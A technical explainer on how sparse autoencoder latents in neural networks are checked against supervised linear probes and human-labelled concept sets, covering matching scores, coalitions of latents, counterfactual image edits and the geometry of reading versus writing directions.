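# Checking sparse features against supervised probes and human concepts

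## Sparse features, supervised probes and human concept sets

A neural network turns its input, such as a sentence or a photograph, into long lists of numbers and computes its output from them. Interpretability researchers try to work out what those numbers represent. One widely used tool is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small second network that rebuilds each list from a few active units out of a large set. These units are called latents, and some of them seem to match human concepts. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) describes two well-known latents, one for words beginning with "w" in the small language model Pythia-70M and one for the Golden Gate Bridge in Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet.

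Such an impression can mislead, because people often form it from a handful of inputs on which the latent fires. Researchers can test it against linear probes and concept sets. A linear probe is a simple classifier trained on labelled examples to read one property off the network's numbers. A concept set is a list of human-defined properties, with examples marked as having or lacking each one.

### Activations and directions

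A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer it computes a vector for each token, called an activation, which may have several hundred numbers in a small model and several thousand in a large one. Many image models do the same with square patches of a picture.

Single numbers in the vector are hard to interpret, since one neuron often responds to several unrelated things. Most of the work on SAEs and probes therefore starts from the linear representation hypothesis. Lee and colleagues quote the wording that became popular in 2022: "neural networks represent input features as directions in activation space". The dot product of an activation with a concept's direction measures how strongly the concept is present. In the classic example from word vectors, the vector for "queen" lies close to the vector for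 "king" plus a fixed step from male to female. One activation can have large dot products with many directions at once. In an example from *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025), the same input scores high for "tallness", "symmetry", "peak" and perhaps "Matterhorn".

Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak (2026), in *Beyond a Bag of Features*, write out the form of the hypothesis that SAE research usually assumes:

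$$x = b + \sum_i f_i d_i$$

Here $x$ is the activation, $b$ is a constant offset, each $d_i$ is the direction of one concept, and each $f_i \ge 0$ is the strength of that concept in the current input. There are presumably far more concepts than dimensions, so the directions cannot all be at right angles to each other, and the concepts interfere a little.

*Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) separates three claims that the word "linear" can refer to: a simple classifier can read the concept from the activation, pushing the activation along a direction changes the model's output, and the activation is a sum of such directions. A probe needs only the first to hold, while an SAE assumes the third, which is a much stronger claim.

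It is unclear how far the hypothesis holds. The strong version says that every feature the network uses has its own direction, but Lee and colleagues collect counterexamples. GPT-2 small and Mistral 7B arrange the days of the week in a circle, and one kind of recurrent network stores a token's position in nested rings. The weak version says only that some features are directions, and almost no finding could refute it. Results also vary with the test data. GloVe word vectors reached 75% accuracy on analogies of the king and queen type but fell below 30% on a larger collection. Lee and colleagues therefore want anyone who claims linearity to name the model, layer, feature and data set, and to state whether the model uses the feature or the feature is merely readable.

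### What a sparse autoencoder computes

For an activation $x$ with $d$ numbers, an SAE with $m$ latents ($m$ much larger than $d$) computes

$$z = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{dec}}$$

The first equation is the encoder. It produces $z$, a list of $m$ latent values, nearly all of them zero. The second is the decoder, which adds up a few vectors to give $\hat{x}$, the reconstruction. Every latent thus has two vectors of its own. Its row in $W_{\text{enc}}$ is the encoder direction, which decides when the latent fires; its column in $W_{\text{dec}}$ is the decoder direction, which the latent adds to the reconstruction. Training adjusts both matrices and both offsets on a large stock of unlabelled activations. Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *Jumping Ahead*, give the general objective, which in its basic form is

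$$\mathcal{L}(x) = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda\, S(z)$$

The first term measures the reconstruction error, $S$ penalises the use of many latents, and $\lambda$ sets the exchange rate between the two. The main designs differ in how they keep $z$ sparse:

- The original ReLU design sets negative latent values to zero and uses the sum of the remaining values (the L1 norm) as $S$, which has the side effect of shrinking every value.
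- Gated SAEs split the decision whether a latent fires from the estimate of how strongly it does.
- TopK SAEs keep the $k$ largest latent values for each activation, set the rest to zero and need no penalty.
- BatchTopK SAEs spread the same budget over a batch of activations, so that one token can use more latents than another.
- JumpReLU SAEs learn a threshold for each latent, below which its value becomes zero, and penalise the plain count of active latents (L0).

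TopK and BatchTopK fix the sparsity by construction, whereas a learned threshold can miss its target. In *Analysis of Variational Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), adding noise before the threshold left a JumpReLU SAE with as few as 122 active latents instead of the intended 256. SAEs also vary widely in size. Rajamanoharan and colleagues trained SAEs with about 131,000 latents on Google's Gemma 2 9B, and Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, trained one with 16 million on GPT-4.

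The training objective doesn't refer to human concepts. It rewards accurate reconstruction from few active latents, and the hope is that the latents that achieve this are also meaningful, but they may not be. Gao and colleagues describe an extreme case in which an infinitely wide SAE gives every possible activation its own latent and reconstructs perfectly with one latent active at a time, without revealing any structure. Milder failures occur in practice, including splitting, where one concept is spread over several narrower latents, and absorption, where a general latent fails to activate on cases that a more specific latent covers.

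### What a probe computes

A probe starts from the other end, with a concept already chosen. Researchers run the network on examples with the label $y = 1$ (concept present) or $y = 0$ (absent), store the activations, and fit a weight vector $w$ and an offset $b$. The usual choice is logistic regression, which turns a dot product into a probability:

$$p(x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot x + b)}}$$

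Training picks the $w$ and $b$ that minimise the cross-entropy, the average of $-[\,y \log p(x) + (1-y)\log(1-p(x))\,]$ over the labelled examples. An example adds a lot to this average if the probe is confident and wrong, and almost nothing if it is confident and right. A probe is dense when $w$ can have nonzero entries for every dimension of the activation.

The difference-in-means direction is simpler still and involves no training:

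$$w_{\text{DM}} = \mu^{+} - \mu^{-}$$

where $\mu^{+}$ and $\mu^{-}$ are the average activations of the positive and the negative examples. The dot product $w_{\text{DM}} \cdot x$ then serves as the score. With matched pairs, such as two versions of a sentence that differ in one respect, the subtraction cancels whatever the pair has in common, as *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) notes. The two recipes can give different vectors for the same labels. According to *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026), the difference in means depends only on the centres of the two groups, while logistic regression uses every training example to find the best boundary. Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, treat the better boundary as a possible drawback, because it may tilt away from the direction along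 which the network encodes the concept.

A sparse probe is a supervised classifier that may use only $k$ SAE latents (or neurons). The labels are used to choose among latents that the SAE learned without labels. Gao and colleagues used $k = 1$. For each of 61 labelled text tasks, they fitted a separate logistic probe to every latent and kept the best one.

### What a concept set records

For text, a typical concept set is the 113 yes-or-no tasks that Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) assembled for *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*. One task labels athletes by whether they play basketball, so Jimmy Butler gets a 1 and Steve Balboni gets a 0. Other tasks mark newspaper headlines that ran on the front page, or sentences that contain the phrase "living room". For images, Lee and colleagues describe ImageNet-X, in which human annotators marked photographs for attributes such as the object's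 size or position. One research group tested whether a linear classifier could predict those marks from the second-to-last layer of two image models.

Some labels are produced without a person looking at each example. For *AxBench*, a benchmark for detecting concepts in language models and steering the models with them, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) had a language model write texts that express given concepts, with 500 concepts per task. For the evaluation they added hard negatives, which are texts that use a related word in another sense. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) pairs a grammatical position with a word, such as "actor" as the subject, so the label follows from the wording of the sentence. Labels can also be graded instead of yes or no. Bolik and colleagues use ratings from psychology experiments in which people judged how typical an item is of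 its category. Most people, for example, find a robin a more typical bird than a penguin.

A label describes the input, however carefully it was annotated. Labeling a sentence as mentioning a living room, for example, doesn't show whether the network represents that fact.

### Four scores on one small example

Suppose a concept set has ten short texts, four about basketball and six about other things. A latent takes the values 9, 7, 4 and 0 on the basketball texts and 5, 2, 0, 0, 0 and 0 on the others. It counts as firing whenever its value is above zero.

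The feature fires on five texts, and three are about basketball. Its precision, the share of firings that are correct, is 3/5 = 0.60. Its recall, the share of basketball texts it fires on, is 3/4 = 0.75. The F1 score is the harmonic mean of the two, 2 × 0.60 × 0.75 / (0.60 + 0.75) = 0.67. It drops sharply if either is low.

AUROC, which needs no cut-off, is the chance that a randomly chosen positive example scores above a randomly chosen negative one, with ties counted as half. The four positive and six negative texts form 24 such pairs. The positives with scores of 9 and 7 are each above all six negatives, the one with 4 is above five, and the one with 0 ties with four and is below two. The total is 6 + 6 + 5 + 2 = 19 out of 24, or 0.79. Guessing gives 0.5.

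Precision and recall catch different mistakes. Gao and colleagues discuss a latent that fires at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". The explanation "fires on the word *stop*" has excellent recall because it covers every firing, but poor precision because the latent doesn't fire on most uses of the word. A score based mainly on recall would accept this explanation.

Precision and F1 also depend on how rare the concept is in the test set. If the example had sixty off-topic texts instead of six, with the same mix of values, recall and AUROC would not change, but the latent would fire wrongly on twenty texts. Precision would fall to 3/23, about 0.13, and F1 to 0.22. Two studies of the same latent can therefore report very different F1 scores simply because one used more negative examples.

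### Why researchers check the methods against each other

The methods start from different material and answer different questions.

| | Takes in | Returns | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAE | Unlabelled activations | Thousands to millions of unnamed latents, each with an encoder and a decoder direction | Which few directions rebuild this activation cheaply? |
| Linear probe | Activations with labels for one concept | One direction and a score for each input | Can a linear rule read this label from the activation? |
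| Concept set | Inputs and people's definitions, with no network involved | A label for each input and concept | Which distinctions do people draw among these inputs? |

Researchers cross-check sparse features because no one has a list of the concepts a language model really uses. With such a list, they could simply compare each latent against it. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025), Kantamneni and colleagues, and Wu and colleagues all name its absence as the basic obstacle to judging SAEs. A programmer who writes a tax calculator names its variables, but any concepts a language model has formed arose unlabeled as training adjusted its weights to predict text. Researchers can build artificial activations from directions they choose, as Bolik and colleagues did with 70 directions, but this gives them a list only for the artificial activations.

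In its absence, most work on SAEs has relied on proxies such as reconstruction error and sparsity. Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, argue that a dictionary of latents can be large, sparse and close to orthogonal without matching anything a person would recognise. On image models, they found that the established measures of interpretability did not correlate with one another, or with a score based on how well a language model could predict when a latent fires from a description of it. Human labels add outside information, but Gao and colleagues acknowledge that a test built on them assumes in advance which features are natural.

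Comparing methods is useful because they tend to fail for different reasons, but their results are not independent. The SAE and the probe use the same activations, and the probe is trained on the labels. That training almost guarantees that the probe will agree with the labels on the training examples, so testing their agreement requires new examples.

Say that two methods agree when they pick out roughly the same fresh inputs. Seven patterns are then possible.

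| What agrees | Reading at first sight | Rival reading |
|---|---|---|
| Latent, probe and labels | The model carries a concept that people share, and the SAE has isolated it | All three follow something that merely accompanies the concept in these examples |
| Probe and labels | The concept is readable, but the SAE missed it or spread it over many latents | The probe pieces the label together from other properties |
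| Latent and labels | The SAE found the concept, and the probe had too few or too skewed examples | A chance match among a great many latents |
| Latent and probe | The labels contain mistakes or gaps | Both respond to the same misleading cue |
| Latent alone | The model draws a distinction that nobody annotated | An artefact of sparse training |
| Probe alone | The probe learned a quirk of its training examples | The probe is right, and both the labels and the latent are too narrow |
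| Labels alone | The model does not carry the distinction at this layer | The model carries it in a form that no single direction captures, such as a circle |

A latent should rarely match the labels when the probe does not, because a ReLU or JumpReLU latent is itself a linear classifier. It fires when the dot product of its encoder direction with the activation passes a threshold. If the latent separates the labels well, a good linear probe must exist, so either the probe was poorly trained or the latent matched the labels by chance in a search through many latents.

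Bolik and colleagues found the opposite problem in their main experiment, where latents followed the network's own similarities and departed from human judgement. They used no probe and measured the similarity of two words by the overlap between their sets of active latents, chiefly in the small model Gemma 3 270M. The overlaps recovered human categories no better than the raw activations did, and within most categories they had almost no correlation with people's typicality ratings. They matched the similarities between the raw activations more closely. The SAE may therefore describe the model faithfully, and the model may organise birds and furniture differently from people. The measure may also have discarded the gradation that typicality depends on, because overlap counts a weakly active latent the same as a strongly active one.

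## How a sparse feature is matched to a labelled concept

The latents of an SAE have no names, so comparing them with a concept set first requires finding which latent, if any, matches each label. Researchers run the labelled examples through the network and the SAE, record the value of every latent on every example, and search for the latent or small group of latents that best reproduces the labels. To judge which match is best, some researchers consider only whether a latent fires, others use the strength of its response, and some let several latents represent one concept.

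### The latent with the best F1 score

The simplest method reduces each latent to a yes-or-no signal. The latent counts as on for an example when its value is above zero, and as off otherwise. Researchers then compute the F1 score of every latent against the labels and keep the winner:

$$l_a^{*} = \arg\max_{l} F_1(y_a,\; z_{\text{bin}}^{l})$$

Here $y_a$ is the list of labels for concept $a$, and $z_{\text{bin}}^{l}$ is the on-off record of latent $l$ over the same examples.

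In an example set of 1,000 items, 100 have the concept. Latent A fires on 60 items, and 50 of them have the concept, so its precision is 0.83, its recall is 0.50 and its F1 score is 0.625. Latent B fires on 50 other items, 40 of which have the concept, so its F1 score is 0.533. The method returns A and drops B, although B fires on 40 items with the concept that A misses.

Precision and recall together can hint at why a match is only partial. Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) applied this reasoning to single neurons of language models in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*. Low precision with high recall suggests that the neuron responds to something broader than the label, or to several unrelated things. High precision with low recall, which latent A also has, suggests something narrower than the label. For example, a neuron might respond only to French nouns when the label is French text.

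The F1 score depends on the threshold above which a latent counts as firing. With a threshold of zero, the basketball latent in the ten-text example above scored 0.67. If only values above 3 counted as firing, one of its two false alarms would disappear and the score would rise to 0.75. But tuning the threshold is another way to fit the labels by accident, so researchers who tune it need fresh examples for the final score.

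### The latent with the lowest probe loss

A one-latent probe uses the strength of the response and needs no cut-off. For each latent, researchers fit a logistic regression with that latent's value as the only input, then keep the latent whose regression has the lowest cross-entropy. The weight can be negative, in which case lower values indicate the concept. Gao and colleagues ran this test in 2024 on their 61 text tasks. They took each latent's value before the step that sets most values to zero, so the probe could use values that the step would have removed.

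Nasiri-Sarvi, Rivaz and Hosseini (2025) later used the same test on images and captions in *SPARC*. They trained one set of 8,192 latents jointly on the image model DINO and the two halves of CLIP, which was trained to match pictures with captions. The aim was for each latent to mean the same thing in all three. Of the 601 labels in the Open Images test set, they kept the 432 with at least 50 positive examples. Averaged over these labels, the best latent's loss was 0.535 on CLIP's image half, 0.565 on its text half and 0.541 on DINO.

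Guessing on balanced labels gives a loss of 0.693. The typical best latent has a loss of 0.535, the same as a probe that always gives the right answer a probability of about 59%, so it is informative but far from a clean detector. An earlier joint method had losses between 0.637 and 0.649, which correspond to probabilities of about 52 to 53% for the right answer.

The probe loss can improve even when models agree less on what a latent stands for. When Nasiri-Sarvi and colleagues removed both mechanisms that tie the models together, the loss improved for all three inputs, but agreement between the models fell from 0.80 to 0.17 on a scale from 0 to 1. They measured this agreement by the labels of each latent's top images. They use the probe loss to rank methods under identical conditions and don't read it as a measure of interpretability.

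### Overlap with regions of an image

Matching units to labels is older than SAEs. *Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) matched the units of image classifiers to concepts, using annotations that mark where in a picture each concept appears. The annotations come from Broden, a dataset that merges several existing collections and labels scenes, objects, parts, materials, textures and colours, mostly pixel by pixel.

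For each unit they found the value that it exceeds at only 0.5% of all image locations. Everything above that value counts as lit. They enlarged the unit's coarse map to the size of the annotation and computed the intersection over union (IoU):

$$\mathrm{IoU}_{k,c}=\frac{\sum |M_k\cap L_c|}{\sum |M_k\cup L_c|}$$

$M_k$ is the region where unit $k$ is active, $L_c$ is the region that annotators marked as concept $c$, and the sums run over the images. A unit counted as a detector for its best-matching concept if the IoU was above 0.04.

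An IoU cut-off of 0.04 is low. IoU and F1 are calculated from the same counts, and IoU = F1 / (2 − F1), so this cut-off corresponds to an F1 score of about 0.08. Latent A in the example has an IoU of 50/110, or 0.45. Bau and colleagues report that other cut-offs change the number of detectors but not the order of the networks.

They also ran a control that later work on SAEs has adapted. They applied a random rotation to the 256 units of one layer in AlexNet, an early image classifier, which replaces each unit with a mixture of all of them. The rotated layer contains the same information, and a linear probe would do just as well on it. But the number of distinct concepts with a matching unit fell by 80%. The matches therefore depended on the particular units that training had produced, and chance could not explain most of them.

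For units that people had already found interpretable, human raters accepted 71% of the automatic labels in the last convolutional layer and 37% in the first. They accepted 91% and 82%, respectively, of the labels that people had written.

*Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023) questions the scale of the result. Even in ResNet, the most interpretable network by this measure, only a small fraction of units pass the 4% overlap threshold, and only about a quarter of the concepts match any unit. The overlap also does not show whether the network would behave differently without the unit.

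*Net2Vec* (2018) starts from each of 682 concepts and looks for the unit that best outlines it, whereas Bau and colleagues start from each unit and look for a concept. Their approach can leave most concepts unmatched. Starting from the concept, as the F1 and probe-loss methods above also do, always returns a unit, however poor the match, so a "best match" means nothing without its score.

### Probes restricted to a few latents

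If one latent is not enough, a k-sparse probe can combine up to $k$ of them. Choosing which ones is hard because 4,096 latents form more than 11 billion possible sets of three. Gurnee and colleagues describe the usual shortcut, which is to score each unit separately, keep the $k$ highest, and fit a new logistic regression on those alone. The score can be the difference between the unit's average on positive and negative examples, its mutual information with the label (how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other), or its weight in a dense probe trained with a penalty on large weights. They also describe a slower method that starts with many units and repeatedly refits the probe, dropping the units with the smallest weights each time, and an exact search that is feasible only for small $k$.

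They developed this for neurons, testing more than 100 properties in seven language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. Karvonen and colleagues then made k-sparse probing of latents one of the eight tests in SAEBench, which they ran on over 200 SAEs. *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training* (2026) uses a recent version of the protocol, with 35 yes-or-no tasks from five text collections, on topics such as the profession in a biography, the sentiment of a product review and the language of a speech. Each task has 4,000 training texts and 1,000 test texts, all cut to 128 tokens. The SAE encodes every token, and the probe receives each latent's average over the text. The study fits separate probes on one, two, five and all latents.

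According to *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026), the test is meant to show whether a concept lines up with a small part of the dictionary, and high accuracy with very few latents means that it does. A newer variant of the test in SAEBench uses the 113 tasks that Kantamneni and colleagues collected. But high accuracy is weak evidence without a baseline. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), SAEs with part of their weights frozen at random values came within 3 to 8% of fully trained ones when the probe was limited to five latents.

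Several details of the set-up affect which latents win:

- Averaging over a text hides where a latent fired. Gurnee and colleagues point out that a unit for French nouns and a unit for French verbs would both look like detectors of French. *AbsTopK* (2025) compared averages with maxima on the same 35 tasks and found averages slightly better.
- The negative examples decide what the probe can tell apart. If a test for "politician" contrasts politicians' names with random words, a unit for people in general will do well. If it contrasts them only with other names, a unit for anything political will.
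- The choice of latents is part of the training. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tunes its probes by cross-validation, in which each part of the training data takes a turn as the check, and it chooses the latents afresh each time. Otherwise the examples used for the check would already have influenced the choice.

### Coalitions joined by OR

A k-sparse probe returns a weighted sum, which can be hard to put into words. A coalition is simpler, because it fires whenever at least one of its members fires. In the running example, "A or B" fires on 110 items, and 90 of them have the concept. Precision is 0.82, barely below that of A alone, while recall rises from 0.50 to 0.90 and F1 reaches 0.857. If the SAE has spread the concept over two latents, best-F1 matching would find only a mediocre match, even though the coalition matches the concept well.

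Picking the two latents with the highest individual scores won't reliably find this pair. Suppose a third latent fires on almost the same items as A and has an F1 score of 0.62. It ranks above B, but joining it to A adds next to nothing. Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, avoid the problem with a greedy procedure that they call Fully-Binary Matching Pursuit:

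1. Compare every latent with the positive items that the coalition does not yet cover, and select the best.
2. Join it to the coalition by OR.
3. Stop without it if the F1 score of the whole coalition fails to rise.
4. Otherwise strike the items it covers from the list of uncovered positives and start again, up to a maximum of $k$ latents.

A comes first in the example. Measured against the fifty positive items that remain, B has an F1 score of 0.80 and the near-copy of A scores about zero, so B comes second.

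For step 1, Klotz and colleagues recommend the $F_{0.5}$ score, a variant of F1 that gives precision more weight than recall. Other members can make up for what one latent misses, but under OR nothing can cancel a false alarm. (Their formula for the overall score prints AND in place of OR, apparently by mistake, since the algorithm and the later tests use OR.)

Adding latents to a coalition can raise its F1 score, but each one makes the match harder to use. The score rises whenever the new latent's precision on newly covered items is above half the current score, so at 0.857 any precision above 43% is enough. A latent C that fires on ten new items, only five of them correctly, would still lift the score to 0.864. The match with three latents scores slightly higher than the match with two, but a person can't inspect, monitor or switch off a single latent for the concept, and C is wrong on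 half of the items it adds. Klotz and colleagues accept this point for large coalitions. When they allowed up to 20 latents, half of their 312 bird attributes needed no more than five. They suggest that the SAE hasn't properly learned the few attributes that needed more than ten.

OR is also the wrong connective for some concepts. It suits a concept that the SAE has split into kinds, such as "dog" when separate latents respond to different breeds. Klotz and colleagues motivate coalitions with "striped belly", for which one latent may respond to stripes and another to bellies. This concept requires AND, because OR would also fire on striped wings and plain bellies. A k-sparse probe can express AND by giving both latents a positive weight and setting the offset so that neither is enough alone. One of the study's own examples, "orange upperparts", seems to show the problem with OR, since three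 of the four images with the strongest response showed birds that were orange underneath.

### Birds, everyday objects and the untrained baseline

Klotz and colleagues tested the procedure on two image collections. CUB has photographs of birds labelled with 312 attributes, such as bill shape or breast pattern. COCO has everyday scenes labelled with 80 kinds of object. The activations came from CLIP and from DINOv2, a model trained on images alone, with a single vector per image. They trained four types of SAE on these activations: TopK, BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka, which nests smaller dictionaries inside a larger one and trains each to reconstruct the activation by itself. Dictionary sizes doubled from 128 latents up to 4,096. All types except JumpReLU had a budget of 32 active latents per image, so their average latent fires on a quarter of the images in the smallest dictionary and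 on fewer than one in a hundred in the largest.

A raw matching score is misleading across such a range. An untrained SAE with random weights also has latents that fire on some images and not on others, and a search through thousands of them will turn up some that resemble the labels. Klotz and colleagues found that this accidental score rose steadily from 128 to 4,096 latents, for both collections and both models. They therefore put an untrained SAE through the same search and subtract its score:

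$$\Delta\text{MATCHScore} = \text{MATCHScore} - F_{1,\text{rng}}$$

MATCHScore is the average F1 score over all attributes, and $F_{1,\text{rng}}$ is the same average for the untrained SAE. The subtraction also helps correct for attributes that many images share, which raise the F1 score of even an indiscriminate latent. In the running example, a latent that fires on all 1,000 items has an F1 score of 0.18.

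The untrained SAE was also useful for checking other measures. With CLIP, the matching score dropped clearly when Klotz and colleagues replaced trained SAEs with an untrained one or with random activations. A popular score for whether similar images activate a latent barely changed. On another measure, of whether images keep the same neighbours after encoding, the untrained SAE scored higher than the trained ones.

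Coalitions of up to three latents beat single latents for every type of SAE on both collections, and the $F_{0.5}$ version was usually the best. The greedy search was essential to this. On COCO, Matryoshka SAEs of 256 and 2,048 latents had corrected scores of 0.08 and 0.16 with ten latents chosen by their individual F1 scores, compared with 0.34 and 0.40 with the greedy search. Scores were higher on objects than on birds, which Klotz and colleagues explain by COCO having fewer, more distinct categories. Rare attributes were matched poorly. For "purple underparts", none of the top four images showed the attribute.

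Klotz and colleagues trained a logistic probe for each attribute on the original activations as an upper bound, and scored its yes-or-no answers in the same way. On the bird attributes with CLIP, every SAE scored well below the probe at every size. They conclude that individual latents recover only part of the attribute information in the activations. The gap shows that there is more information to recover, but not where it went. The SAE may have lost it in reconstruction or spread it over more than three latents, and some of it may lie in the activation strengths that the on-off conversion discards. The probe also had an advantage because it was fitted to the labels.

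### Changing one attribute in the image

A latent can match a label because it responds to something that usually accompanies the concept. To test for this, Klotz and colleagues made pairs of images that differ in one attribute and checked whether the matched latents changed with it. For birds, they had an image generator alter the attribute, for example from a solid to a spotted breast, and leave the bird, its pose and the background otherwise unchanged. For scenes, they only removed objects, since inserting one often produces an implausible picture.

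Their TAPAScore takes the coalition for the attribute that the edit adds and the coalition for the one it removes:

$$\text{TAPAScore} = \Delta_{\text{add}} - \Delta_{\text{rem}}$$

Each $\Delta$ is the share of edited images on which the coalition fires minus the share of originals on which it does. For example, suppose a solid breast becomes spotted in 100 image pairs. If the coalition for "spotted" fires on 20 originals and 70 edited images, $\Delta_{\text{add}}$ is 0.50. If the coalition for "solid" goes from 80 to 40, $\Delta_{\text{rem}}$ is −0.40, and the score is 0.90 out of a possible 2. For COCO, where nothing is added, the maximum is 1. Untrained SAEs and random activations scored close to zero. The test goes beyond correlation by showing that a latent responds to the attribute itself, but it does not show that the model uses the latent.

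The edits varied in quality. The final scene set kept 2,534 of 9,000 candidates, and a person had checked each one. The bird set kept 2,933 of 3,063 pairs, but people reviewed only those that an automatic classifier had flagged. In a blind recheck, they rejected 10.7% of the unflagged pairs, so about one bird pair in ten may be faulty.

With CLIP, the two scores moved together in some cases and apart in others as the dictionaries grew:

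| SAE type | Birds: corrected matching score | Birds: TAPAScore | Objects: corrected matching score | Objects: TAPAScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK | Peaks at 512 latents, then falls | Follows the matching score | Level or rising | Falls in the larger dictionaries |
| Matryoshka | Peaks at 256, then falls | Follows the matching score | Level or rising | Rises until 2,048, but lower overall than the other types |
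| TopK | Rises until 2,048 | Peaks early, then falls sharply | Rises, then levels off | Falls in the larger dictionaries |
| JumpReLU | Dips at 256, then rises until 4,096 | Roughly level | Rises, then levels off | Falls only at 4,096 |

Across all SAE types and sizes, better matching scores on the bird attributes correlated with higher TAPAScores, most clearly for coalitions chosen by $F_{0.5}$. On objects, the correlation was near zero for coalitions and negative for single latents. Picking the SAE with the best matching score would therefore have worked reasonably well on birds, except for the large TopK dictionaries, and no better than chance on objects.

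One match on COCO suggests how this can happen. In a TopK SAE with 2,048 latents, the top four images for the best "sports ball" latent were all of tennis, and one had neither the label nor a visible ball. A latent for tennis scenes will match the label well in ordinary photographs, where balls and courts occur together, but it may keep firing after an editor has erased the ball. Klotz and colleagues conclude that oversized dictionaries improve the statistical match but weaken the real response to the attribute. The edited images may also contribute. Ordinary classifiers trained on the same labels also did worse on them, with F1 falling from 0.63 to 0.42 on objects and from 0.58 to 0.42 on birds. The narrow latents of a large dictionary could be especially sensitive to images that look slightly off.

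A second check measured how often the coalition of matched latents switched on or off for attributes that the edit had not touched. This happened in 12% of cases on objects and 21% on birds. Klotz and colleagues call this low, but 21% is a fair amount of drift for a test meant to isolate a single attribute. However, random drift could not have produced a high TAPAScore, because switches in opposite directions cancel out in the score.

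Klotz and colleagues recommend dictionaries of moderate size, but their evidence comes mostly from CLIP. With DINOv2, the TAPAScore fell much less in the larger dictionaries, and for Matryoshka SAEs on birds, the score was highest in the largest dictionaries.

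## Why a feature and a probe for the same concept can point in different directions

Once a latent matches a labelled concept, a natural next step is to check whether it points the same way as a probe for that concept. The usual measure is the cosine of the angle between two vectors:

$$\cos(u,v)=\frac{u\cdot v}{\lVert u\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert}$$

The cosine between two vectors is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions. Researchers can compute it from the weights alone. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, the size of an activation in Llama 3.1 8B, two random directions typically have a cosine within about 0.016 of zero, and the closest of 16,384 random directions to a given vector would have a cosine of only about 0.06. A cosine of 0.3 between a latent and a probe is therefore far above chance, though it looks like a poor match.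 Whether the match is poor depends on which vectors were compared.

### Directions that read and directions that write

A latent's encoder direction is used to compute the latent's value from the activation, and its decoder direction is used to build the reconstruction. Supervised methods also produce these two kinds of vector. A probe's weights are used to predict a concept from the activation, while a difference in means is the average change in the activation when the concept is present.

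*On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues, 2013) works out this distinction for brain recordings, calling the reading vector a filter and the other vector a pattern.

| | Filter: reads the concept | Pattern: describes what the concept adds |
|---|---|---|
| SAE latent | Encoder direction | Decoder direction |
| Supervised method | Probe weights | Difference in means |

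A probe's weights detect a concept, as a latent's encoder direction does, while the decoder direction is what the latent adds to the reconstruction. The encoder and decoder directions of a single latent differ considerably. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) reports an average cosine between them of about 0.8 for SAEs on Gemma 2 9B, falling to about 0.55 in early layers, and lower still for SAEs on Llama 3.1 8B. If a latent's two directions have a cosine of 0.55, a probe that exactly matches the encoder direction will also have a cosine of only 0.55 with the decoder direction.

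*Learning Encoding-Decoding Direction Pairs to Unveil Concepts of Influence* (Doumanoglou, Driessens and Zarpalas, 2025) calls the writing vector the "encoding direction" and the reading vector the "decoding direction", because the names refer to the network's own coding. This can cause confusion, since an SAE's encoder reads and its decoder writes. The paper uses the reading vector to find where in an image a concept appears, and the writing vector to test how the network's prediction changes when the concept gets stronger or weaker.

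### The best weights for reading a concept

Suppose the positive and negative examples have different average activations but scatter around their averages in the same way. The covariance matrix $\Sigma$ describes this scatter. Its diagonal holds the variance of each number in the activation, and its other entries show how pairs of numbers vary together.

A weight vector $w$ gives each example the score $w \cdot x$. The average scores of the two groups differ by $w \cdot \Delta\mu$, where $\Delta\mu$ is the difference in means, and the scores within each group have a variance of $w^{\top}\Sigma w$. A good probe makes the gap large compared with the scatter. Since the length of $w$ doesn't matter, the gap can stay fixed at 1 while $w$ varies to make the scatter as small as possible:

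$$\min_w\; w^{\top}\Sigma w \quad \text{subject to} \quad w\cdot\Delta\mu = 1$$

Setting the derivative of $w^{\top}\Sigma w - 2\lambda\,(w\cdot\Delta\mu - 1)$ to zero gives $\Sigma w = \lambda\,\Delta\mu$, and therefore

$$w \propto \Sigma^{-1}\Delta\mu$$

This direction is the Fisher discriminant. Sadeghi and Becker (2026) point out in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* that no other score has a higher AUROC if both groups follow normal distributions with the same covariance. With enough data from such groups, logistic regression finds the same direction, but it may not when there are fewer examples than dimensions, which is common for language models.

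In a small example, the activation has only two numbers, and the concept changes only the first, so $\Delta\mu = (1, 0)$. Both numbers have a variance of 1 and they have a correlation of 0.8:

$$\Sigma=\begin{pmatrix}1 & 0.8\\ 0.8 & 1\end{pmatrix},\qquad \Sigma^{-1}=\frac{1}{0.36}\begin{pmatrix}1 & -0.8\\ -0.8 & 1\end{pmatrix},\qquad w\propto(1,\,-0.8)$$

The cosine between $w$ and the concept's direction is $1/\sqrt{1.64} = 0.78$, although the concept lies entirely on the first axis and the probe is the best possible one.

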